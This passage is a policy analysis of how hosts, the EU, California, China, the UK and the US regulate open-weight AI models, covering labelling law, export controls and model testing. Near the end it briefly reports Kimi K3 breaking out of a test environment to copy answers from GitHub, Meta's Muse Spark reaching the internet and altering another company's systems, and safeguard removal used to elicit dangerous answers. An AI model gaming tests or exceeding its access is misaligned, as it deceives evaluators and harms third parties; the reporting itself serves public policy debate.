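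People who accept the principle can still disagree about what it requires of hosts. Buytaert would make distributors responsible for showing where a model came from and checking that its files are safe to open. A host could do both for the colleague's model and still leave it online. Partnership on AI expects hosts to moderate what they carry, which seems closer to Buytaert's own example of the bar. The group also considers having hosts review models before publication, but notes that this would be awkward for developers who constantly update their work and might make hosts look like publishers.

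A company's ability to enforce a rule doesn't mean that it should write the rule. For a few weeks in 2025, payment companies had more control over Civitai than its users, its staff or the developers of its models. They had no special knowledge of image generators and no public mandate. Klyman's complaint that nobody elected the developers also applies to payment companies and hosts. A host's decision can affect far more models than one developer's policy does. A few companies also dominate the cloud market, so a customer they all refuse may have nowhere comparable to go.

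Hosts can reply that they cannot avoid deciding. If Hugging Face leaves the colleague's model online while it waits for a court or a parliament, that is also a decision, and it harms her. This argument is strong when the model is clearly wrong, and stronger when criminal law already covers such images, because the host is then enforcing a rule that a legislature made. It is a much weaker justification for removing a song by a fake Xi Jinping.

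Hosts would have a better claim to this power if they published their rules in advance, gave reasons for each removal and let an independent party hear appeals. Partnership on AI also asks them to publish regular reports on violations and enforcement. Hugging Face explained its decision on GPT-4chan well but had no rule to apply. Civitai had a rule in May 2025, but the companies that insisted on it never had to justify it to the people it affected.

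Making hosts responsible for whatever they control also gives them a reason to control less. Gorwa and Veale describe Shoggoth, a marketplace launched in 2023 that spreads models across its users' computers so that nobody can moderate them. Its founders could truthfully say that they had no way to remove a harmful model.

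## Use limits written by legislatures in the EU, California, China and the UK

A legislature can ban a use for everyone in its territory, including people who got an altered model from a torrent and never saw a licence. Henderson and Lemley prefer statutes to developers' terms partly because lawmakers have to act in public. Legislatures differ in how much they leave to developers. The European Union (EU) bans some uses itself. California requires developers to act against companies that strip the labels from AI-made pictures. Chinese authorities give developers a list of content to keep out of their models, and the UK has passed a law against possessing certain models.

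### Banned uses in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned some uses of AI since February 2025. For example, nobody may build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and the police may not use a personality profile alone to predict that a person will commit a crime. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act exempts many open source AI systems from its other rules but not from the bans.

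Suppose the police in Lyon run DeepSeek's R1 on their own computers to guess from social media posts which residents will commit fraud. R1's MIT licence allows this. BLOOM's licence would have forbidden it, but the BigScience volunteers who made BLOOM would never have found out. The AI Act applies whichever model the police use, and a French authority can demand their records and order them to stop.

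The word "solely" makes this ban narrower than BLOOM's. If the police already had evidence against a resident, such as a series of strange bank transfers, they could use AI to help assess it. That seems a sensible place to draw the line, and years of argument with police forces and civil liberties groups helped legislators find it.

Precise wording can also leave people unprotected. The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. In its guidance, the European Commission interprets this ban as covering only biometric data, such as faces and voices. The ban therefore doesn't protect employees whose boss runs R1 over their emails to guess who is depressed, although it would apply if the boss analysed webcam recordings instead.

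The Act does put AI that helps decide promotions in a separate "high-risk" class. Employers may use such systems only with safeguards such as human oversight. These rules were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules until December 2027. Until then the employees depend mainly on data protection and employment law.

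The same agreement, reached more than three years after Civitai went online, added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. Legislators are slow, and people can do a lot of harm with an open-weight model in that time.

Developers can set some limits before a law takes effect. BigScience took BLOOM's ban on exploiting vulnerable groups from the European Commission's draft of the AI Act, almost three years before the Act's ban applied. Users who wanted to behave well could therefore follow an early version of the rule.

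### Which licences count as open source

The AI Act also sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which it calls providers. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must prepare documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and these must describe any acceptable use policy. The Act doesn't require providers to have such a policy, and it doesn't specify what one should forbid.

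Providers of open source models can skip these documents if they meet three conditions. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists these as a free and open source licence, no monetisation, and public access to the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. Models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk don't qualify. An exempt provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

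The Commission therefore had to decide how far a developer can restrict use and still call its licence open source. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a licence generally doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, limits use based on the number of users, or makes people buy a separate licence for particular commercial uses. But the Commission accepts narrow safety terms against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and don't discriminate.

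This is more permissive than the Open Source Definition, which allows no restrictions on the field of use. It also separates commercial restrictions from safety measures, which developers tend to mix. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. That requirement is unrelated to harm and would probably disqualify the licences. Amazon's contract for hosts of Ergo looks like a commercial restriction too. Z.ai could describe its security review as a safety measure, but it would have trouble showing that the review was proportionate because the criteria are unpublished.

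It is harder to say whether a Responsible AI Licence would pass. The standard clause, which forbids medical advice from unaccredited systems except in supervised clinics, looks like the kind of term the Commission had in mind. BLOOM's outright ban on medical advice looks less proportionate. CADE notes that the Commission's AI Office will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but that they aren't binding, so a court could eventually disagree.

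People who alter a model can become providers themselves. The guidelines suggest a threshold for this: the alteration must use one third of the computing power used to train the original. Almost nobody who fine-tunes a model for a clinic or a hobby will reach it. This spares small developers but leaves most altered copies on Hugging Face without a provider of their own under these rules. The bans still apply to anyone who uses those copies.

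### California's hidden labels

California's AI Transparency Act requires AI-made pictures, video and audio to contain a hidden label that software can read. The label gives the developer's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. The Act doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't affect the steganography researcher who objected to BLOOM's labelling duty.

California's legislature passed the AI Transparency Act in 2024, and it was due to take effect in January 2026. An October 2025 amendment (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025) delayed it to 2 August 2026. Labelling rules in the EU's AI Act took effect at about the same time. Maxwell (2026) reports in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* that Josh Becker, the state senator behind the Californian law, had worked with EU lawmakers on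 it.

The developer of an open-weight image generator can label every picture its own software makes, but it can't control what other people's copies do. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), as originally passed, dealt with this by making developers contractually require licensees to keep the labelling, and revoke the licence of any licensee known to have disabled it.

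That version was in force for less than two months. On 30 September 2026, California enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes how the law replaced revocation with a process of notice, repair and reporting.

| | From 2 August 2026 | From 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with more than a million monthly users | Those of any size |
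| What the developer does when licensing | Requires labelling by contract | Tells licensees about their legal duties |
| What the developer does about a known breach | Revokes the licence within 96 hours | Ends permission or sends a notice within 72 hours |
| What the licensee then does | Stops using the system | After a notice, repairs the system or stops, and reports back within 96 hours |
| When the developer must tell the Attorney General | Never | If the licensee doesn't report back, or reports doing neither |

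Suppose a California developer publishes an image generator with code that labels every picture. Another California company downloads it, deletes that code and builds an app that puts people's faces into other pictures. Once a journalist sends the developer proof, the developer has 72 hours to send the company a notice. The company then has 96 hours to restore the labels or withdraw the app, and to tell the developer which it has done. If the company doesn't report back in time, the developer must inform California's Attorney General.

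The developer could instead end the company's permission on the Thursday, but this may achieve less than sending a notice, although it sounds tougher. In the text of the law published by CalMatters (2026), the duties to repair or stop and to report back apply to a licensee "that receives a notice". A company that only loses its permission receives no notice, so the developer might have to rely on its licence in court to make the company stop, and would then face the doubts about copyright and contract.

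SB 1000 also changed who can be fined. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that penalties of $5,000 per violation previously applied to developers, large platforms and makers of devices such as cameras. They now apply to any "violator", which should include the Oakland company. The company has probably also become a developer, since it produced a system that Californians can use. For developers, each day counts as a separate violation, so a month without labels could cost the company $150,000.

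State and local officials bring these cases, so a developer's usual problems with copyright, contract and damages don't arise. But individuals can't sue under the Act, so a woman whose face appeared in one of the app's pictures would have to persuade an official to take the case or sue under another law.

### Copies without a known owner

The Act is much less effective when nobody knows who altered the model. SB 1000 requires a developer to act only against an "identifiable" licensee whose breach it knows about, and it states that developers have no duty to monitor or investigate their licensees. The original developer therefore doesn't have to act if an anonymous uploader strips out the labelling code, or if it never learns of a breach.

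This limit is reasonable because developers can't monitor downloaded copies. But it makes the law, much like a licence, dependent on chance discoveries.

Hosts will cover some of the gap, because from 1 January 2027 a site that offers model weights for download may not knowingly offer a system that doesn't add the labels. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* (2026), a post written for software developers before the bill passed, points out that this duty has no size threshold, so it applies to a university's download page as well as to Hugging Face. A host had to worry about perhaps a dozen companies when the Act covered only developers with a million users, but now has to worry about every image generator that anyone uploads.

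The word "knowingly" gives careless hosts an advantage over careful ones, because a host that never checks its models may not know that any of them lack labels. According to the post, hosts' lawyers will prefer blunt measures, such as blocking Californian visitors or requiring uploaders to vouch for their models, to checking each model. Civitai responded to the payment companies with a similarly blunt measure when it removed every real person's likeness. Regulators could help by publishing a simple test for hosts to run, since most of the systems in question are easy to try out.

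A more basic problem with labels in open-weight models is that anyone who has the weights can, according to the same post, remove the labelling step in an afternoon. The Act requires a label that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", though SB 1000 limits the duty to what is technically feasible. Under one reading in the post, this exception removes most of the duty for open-weight models, and under another, publishing them in California is illegal.

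The first reading seems more likely, because a duty to do what is feasible can hardly require the impossible. A developer would then have to release its model with working labels but wouldn't be responsible if other people removed them. A hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned image generator still has to work out which reading applies without a legal department. SB 1000 makes compliance somewhat easier for small developers by letting them use someone else's tool for reading the labels instead of building their own.

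### The dispute over irrevocable licences

An earlier draft of SB 1000 would have kept compulsory licence termination and shortened the deadline to 72 hours. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs objected that open source licences are meant to be perpetual and irrevocable. A developer can't withdraw an Apache 2.0 licence because a user broke a Californian law. The coalition also argued that the power was unnecessary because companies that alter and deploy models were already covered directly. It preferred the EU's approach, in which telling open source users about good practice is enough.

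Kühn (2026) replied for the Software Freedom Conservancy, in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, that the companies were misdescribing these licences. Permissive licences such as MIT let a distributor add further terms. The GPL already ends the rights of a user who breaks it, and it bars distribution by anyone who can't comply with both the licence and the law. Kühn also thought the dispute was irrelevant because none of the widely used systems was truly open source.

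As Kühn pointed out, a developer can add conditions before publishing a model, but this doesn't help with models already published under plain MIT or Apache 2.0. Adding a Californian termination clause to either licence would also remove the certainty users choose it for.

WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people record and verify evidence of abuses, wanted to keep compulsory termination. It argued that a developer's own labels protect nobody once a licensee removes them. When only some AI-made pictures are labelled, people may also mistake an unlabelled fake for a real photograph. These are good reasons to make licensees comply, but WITNESS went too far in claiming that termination was the only available tool. The final law makes licensees comply through the duty to repair or stop, without requiring developers to withdraw permissions they had called permanent.

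The final text largely met the coalition's objection, though it still lets developers terminate a licence. Henderson and Lemley had warned against relying on developers to enforce the state's rules. Under the final text, developers mostly pass on information, and officials decide whether to punish anyone.

This dispute also shows how a public procedure can open draft rules to scrutiny. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) sets out the bill's purpose, lists its supporters and records that the state Senate had passed an earlier version by 33 votes to 1. The committee also described the harms it had in mind, including fake nude pictures of 16 pupils that circulated at a Californian middle school in 2024. The drafts were public, and people with opposing interests read them. Meta, by contrast, can change its policy for Llama without publishing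 a draft or answering objections.

Public scrutiny of the bill got some mistakes fixed but not others. The August post pointed out that a provision on punishing licensees referred to a part of the law that the bill was about to move, and the final text replaced that provision. The post also pointed out that the definition of a hosting platform was ungrammatical and that the bill deleted the definition of "latent" while still requiring a "latent disclosure", but both of these mistakes are now law.

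The usual answer to complaints that legislation can't keep up with AI is to amend it often, and California amended its law quickly here. But a company that redesigned its contracts for 2 August had to redo them eight weeks later. Developers' policies can cause the same problem, since they also change often, sometimes without notice.

### China's list of 31 risks

Chinese law requires companies to keep certain content out of the generative AI they offer to the public. Rules in force since August 2023 forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. China's Cybersecurity Law of 2016 has similar wording. In February 2024 a national standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document on how companies should check for such content. A national standard based on it took effect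 in November 2025.

The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable content in sensitive services such as medical information. Much of the list would fit into BLOOM's licence or Meta's policy.

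Unlike those policies, the document also sets tests. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit discourages companies from blocking every mention of Chinese politics or history. A regulator can measure compliance with these rules far better than with a vague ban on "harm".

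Some of the tests are troubling because questions about a massacre or an imprisoned dissident can count as political risks, and a company whose model answers them honestly may lose its permission to operate. The phrases about subversion are also so broad that officials can apply them to criticism they dislike. Companies can't be sure where the limit is, so they have good reason to be stricter than the text requires.

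Klyman found that Baidu and DeepSeek repeated these official phrases in their own policies. The state wrote these restrictions, but someone reading either policy might mistake them for the company's own choice, like Anthropic's restriction on campaign material. Counting the restrictions in developers' policies therefore overstates how much developers decide.

Chinese developers had no power to keep their government out, and writing their own licences wouldn't have given them any, so China's political bans are a weak argument for leaving limits to developers. Constitutional limits on what a legislature may forbid offer better protection against such bans, provided courts are willing to enforce them. Consultation alone isn't enough. The Chinese authorities published a draft of the 2023 rules for comment and softened it considerably, for instance by exempting models that companies don't offer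 to the public, but they kept the political bans.

The rules apply to services for people in China, but they also affect users elsewhere. DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid some political subjects, and this behaviour is built into the weights that anyone can download. A school in Ohio that runs R1 on its own computers may get an evasive answer about the Tiananmen Square protests, even though Chinese law does not apply to the school and the model's MIT licence allows any use.

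The school can at least replace the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions. Here, being able to remove safeguards easily helped people escape censorship, though it is dangerous when the safeguard is a refusal to write malware. A school in Shanghai has less freedom, because the public services available to it must satisfy the Chinese regulator.

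### The UK's offence of possessing a generator

The UK targets some models themselves. Its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make or adapt a tool for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply one. The tool can be a program, a file or an online service, so the offence covers model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received royal assent, the last step in passing it, on 29 April 2026, according to the British government's page on the Act. But ministers must still bring the offence into force. On 25 August, the official copy of the Act still marked this offence, and similar ones for Scotland and Northern Ireland, as "prospective."

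One clear advantage of banning possession of an open-weight model is that police who find it on a man's laptop don't need to prove which pictures he made with it, where he got it or whether he accepted a licence. Training or sharing the model is also an offence. If a company commits such an offence, directors and managers who agreed to it or knowingly allowed it are guilty too. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) reports that the Act also creates offences covering tools that generate intimate images, which could apply to a model built to make fake nude images of a former colleague.

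Whether the offence covers a model depends on the words "made or adapted for use". They plainly cover a model fine-tuned on abuse images. They probably don't cover the original Stable Diffusion, which criminals have altered but its developers made for general use. A copy whose safeguards someone removed to make adult pornography is harder to classify, because it may also be able to make abuse images. A person who possesses or supplies a model has a defence if they can prove that they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect. Having to prove this could worry an honest hobbyist with hundreds of downloaded models.

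Hosts have separate protection. An internet company that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and removed it promptly after finding out. This is fair to a company with millions of uploads, but as with California's rule for hosts, a company that doesn't check its files faces too little legal risk. A duty to check models that people have reported, or whose names make their purpose obvious, would be a modest addition.

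The offence covers British citizens and companies abroad, but not a foreigner who uploads such a model from another country. This is a serious limit because files can cross borders in seconds. Still, a British user who downloads the model commits an offence by possessing it, and a foreign host that wants British business has good reason to delete it. A licence couldn't do as much, because developers have no power to search homes or imprison people.

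### Who may test

A strict ban can also prevent useful work. Making child sexual abuse images is a crime in the UK, but a tester might have to make one to find out whether a new image generator can produce them. Developers and child protection groups were therefore wary of checking models before release. Such checks matter most for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall a model once its weights are public.

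In November 2025 the UK government announced a plan to let designated AI companies and child safety organisations examine models and check their safeguards (Briefly, *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools' ability*, 2025). Reports of AI-generated abuse material had risen from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025.

According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the final law includes a "Technology Testing Defence", which lets the Secretary of State permit "relevant organisations" to possess generators for suitable purposes, such as finding out what the models can do. The law doesn't contain a fixed list of testers. The police, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator Ofcom have their own defences for handling generators in their official work.

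This arrangement divides the work fairly sensibly. Parliament needed no technical knowledge to decide that nobody should have these models for ordinary use. Developers and specialists can find out whether a particular model is dangerous, and a minister decides who may test it. But a developer may use the defence only with permission, and the power to permit tests doesn't oblige any developer to have its model tested, so a company that would rather not know whether its model is dangerous can still publish it untested.

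If ministers authorised only the companies that make the models to test them, the public would have to trust those companies' accounts of their own products. An independent group could check these accounts, as SecureBio and METR checked OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss, but it would need ministers' permission as well as access to the model. Ministers could make the system more credible by publishing the testers' names and the reasons for any refusal, while keeping the test material secret.

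## Government review and export control of open-weight models in 2026

The British offence covers models made for one obviously criminal purpose, whereas American officials in 2026 argued about models with almost any use, from writing hospital software to attacking computer networks. A government that keeps such a model out of circulation denies it to legitimate and malicious users alike. The dispute was therefore mainly about release decisions and who could host or buy Chinese models, with little discussion of use restrictions.

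### The NTIA's advice to wait

An executive order of October 2023 directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, to study powerful models with public weights. The NTIA published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the open-weight models of the time or to rule out restrictions on later ones.

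The NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence about the most capable models, set thresholds for particular risks, and prepare to act, for instance by restricting access to a model's weights, if the model crossed a threshold. It also wanted officials to consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. If a novice can learn as much about growing a dangerous bacterium from a library as from an open-weight model, releasing the model adds little danger.

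This was good advice for 2024, but it only works if somebody sets the thresholds before a worrying model comes out.

### An export order for two closed models

The Biden administration introduced export controls on model weights in January 2025, but only for closed models, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. The Trump administration withdrew them in May, before companies had to comply. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, suggested that the United States opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

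The first American export order for an AI model came on 12 June 2026 and covered two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, even inside the United States. The legal website Lawfare reports that the department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

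Lawyers had doubts about the order, which treated using software on someone else's servers as a release that needs a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out that Commerce had consistently held that such use is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

It was also blunt, since American customers lost the models along with everyone else. But Anthropic could carry it out because the weights were on servers it controlled. No American agency could have switched off GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released the next day under the MIT licence and advertised as a model that any company could download and run on its own hardware.

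### Kimi K3 under test

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). Between those dates, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model. They published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

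In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 step 17, and the best American models step 28.5. But K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone first got it into the network and told it to attack. They also noted that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

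K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison measures what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

The assessment covered only cybersecurity, and the testers ran only a selection of their usual tests because of the way K3 was hosted. It also went out of date quickly. The testers' score for GLM-5.2 is very close to the one Z.ai published, which makes Z.ai's figure of 54.4 for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark more credible. If that figure is right, another Chinese open-weight model had clearly overtaken K3 by the end of August.

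On 7 August, The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported a claim by Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity company, that K3 had broken out of a British government test environment. *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, reported that the environment blocked most of the internet but left GitHub open for software maintenance. K3 copied the test's code from GitHub and read the answers in it. Frontier Security thought this showed that K3 lacked adequate internal safeguards, while the UK institute blamed the way the test had been set up. Moonshot declined to comment.

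K3 cheated on a test but attacked nobody, so this is weak evidence for keeping it from the public. Closed models had done worse. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta could still have withdrawn Muse Spark 1.1, whereas a developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them.

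### Threats of sanctions and an open letter

American officials were already talking about restrictions when the test results came out. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List in 2025, which would have effectively barred American companies from using their models without a licence. In the week after K3's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open-weight models. Kratsios then accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation, which in this case would mean training it on the output of an Anthropic model.

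So the threats were mostly about copying and competition. The government's testers had just found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking, and nobody was proposing to sanction Moonshot over the result.

Twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026). The copy on Microsoft's website shows that more than 270 had signed by 3 August, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon.

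The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They admit that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are difficult to trace. But they say defenders need models as good as the attackers', and outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can examine. They also think relying on a few closed models is dangerous, because a breach or failure at one company would affect many users.

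They offer no measurements to support these claims. The best evidence for the point about defenders is that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in at the company. This one case shows that open weights can help defenders, but not that they help defenders more than attackers.

The letter opposes "premature restrictions" on open models, which seems to allow for restrictions later. It doesn't suggest who should decide when restrictions are no longer premature, or on what evidence. It also never mentions China or K3, although the threat to ban Chinese models prompted it.

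Many of the signatories had something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run their own models, cloud companies rent out computers for the same purpose, and Replit, whose product helps people write software, has more suppliers to choose from if Chinese models stay legal. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as an opponent of open models. Signing committed OpenAI to very little, since the letter doesn't ask anyone to publish a model.

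### Anthropic's position

Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good".

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for war or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may be riskier here, because developers can't monitor or withdraw them. But a rule against American companies using Chinese models would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be American companies that follow the law.

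He also asks the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities, would be exempt.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter but rejects its optimism about safety. He fears that a model might quickly help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants tests to settle such questions. That is reasonable, but a test before release can only measure what a model helps an attacker do, not how quickly a health service would respond.

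The same test would also have different consequences for the two kinds of model. Suppose a closed model and an open-weight one are both very good at explaining how to alter viruses. The developer of the closed model can add a filter, watch for suspicious customers and probably release it. The developer of the open-weight model has no equivalent safeguards, because users can remove the filter. If the regulator tests both models with their safeguards on, it will be too lenient on the open one. If it tests the open one with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, far fewer open models may pass. I expect most of the argument over a testing law to be about this choice, which Amodei's statement doesn't settle.

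Better safeguards would make the choice easier. Amodei mentions research on training models in separable modules, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, also hope for technical protections and new standards. But Casper and colleagues found that enough further training still defeats existing safeguards.

### What a government reviewer can decide

By August the Trump administration had started a voluntary review of advanced models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls it secretive and says it apparently leaves out open-weight models. He also doubts it is really voluntary, because companies that refuse have to worry about export controls. OpenAI had already held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

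A review like this ends in a decision about the model. If the testers find that a new model is excellent at discovering flaws in hospital software, they could ask the developer to delay release by two months while software companies fix the flaws, or to give security teams early access. If the model is closed, they could also ask the developer to check who its customers are. Once the weights are public, the testers can't give a hospital's security team the model while keeping it from a ransomware gang. Only laws against the gang's conduct distinguish between the two, and those laws already exist.

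A government can do little about a foreign release even when it tests the model in time, as happened with K3. The British and American testers published their findings four days before Moonshot released the weights, but they could not delay the release or require changes. Because they had a hosted version rather than a downloaded copy, they also could not retrain the model to see how dangerous it might become.

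MacCarthy wants open-weight models included in the review and banned if they fail it. He cites Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and got an answer. This proves that the refusals were gone, but not that the answer would have worked, which a proper test would have to determine.

The usual objection to a ban is that it would stop honest companies while criminals downloaded the model anyway. MacCarthy replies that criminals have to get the files from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a cloud company's servers, and that American law can reach both. He is partly right, because few people own the hardware for a model as large as K3, so removing it from the main platforms would deter many casual wrongdoers. But GPT-4chan spread by torrent after Hugging Face blocked it, and a capable criminal group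 could rent servers abroad. MacCarthy accepts that foreign hosts are the real difficulty and proposes cooperation with China, starting with the safety talks the two governments had planned for September.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress has not yet given any agency these powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals, none of which had passed by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stricter state laws.

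Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This matters most for open-weight models, because a regulator cannot effectively block them after release. It could still reverse a mistaken approval of a closed model, so it would have good reason to be stricter with open ones even if the law treated both alike.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, supporter Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom says he hopes for a competitive market of independent verifiers. Such verifiers could do for the public what METR did for OpenAI at the company's invitation. But if developers can choose their verifier, one that often recommends against publishing weights may struggle to find customers.

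The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. For an open-weight model, liability would depend largely on whose model it is after someone has changed it. Suppose a company in Ohio retrains a downloaded model to manage its orders, and the new version breaks into a supplier's computers. If the original developer had to pay, it might stop publishing weights, because it can neither inspect nor repair the Ohio copy. But making only the Ohio company pay would give the developer less reason to test for this kind of behaviour beforehand.

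Evaluators inside American companies would learn nothing about the next version of Kimi, which is developed in China. A foreign developer that wanted American customers might agree to a review, but one that only uploaded its weights would not have to.

### Where export controls still reach

Khawam's view is that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right "chokepoints".

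An export licence is permission for a known supplier to send something to a known recipient. If an American developer published a model on Monday and the Commerce Department ordered it to stop exports on Friday, the developer could take down its own page and Hugging Face could remove the files. But a student in Jakarta who had downloaded them on Tuesday could still pass them on without a licence, and US officials would not know the student had them. American export rules have also generally exempted technology that is already public, so the department might need new legal powers even to give the order.

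Unlike model weights, each chip has to be manufactured and shipped. The table lists the points where a government might still intervene and what it would miss.

| Point of control | Who has to obey | What gets past |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the weights | Developers in the country | Models published abroad |
| Hosting | Platforms and cloud companies that do business in the country | Torrents, foreign hosts and existing copies |
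| Use by companies | Companies that follow the law | Criminals and foreign armies |
| Advanced chips | Chipmakers and data centres | Smuggled chips and models already trained |
| Distillation | Customers of closed developers | Output collected through false accounts |

The Entity List proposal belongs in the third row, which is probably the worst place to act if the aim is safety. The proposal would have prevented American start-ups from using K3 while leaving it available to everyone Amodei is worried about.

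Amodei thinks chips are the most efficient point of control, and the US government has since tightened its controls on them. A rule in force since 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely lost access to this computing power. This could delay dangerous models, but also harmless ones, such as a better free model that a clinic in Nairobi was waiting for.

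These controls will probably buy time at most, as Just Security argued in August about export controls generally. That time may still be useful. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If a government learns from a closed model what attackers will soon be able to do for free, hospitals and software companies have roughly that long to prepare.

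### China's draft export list

The Chinese government is better placed than the American one to stop the release of Moonshot's next Kimi model, since it can give the company orders before the weights are public. In July, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for both openness in AI and "security and controllability". In August, Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

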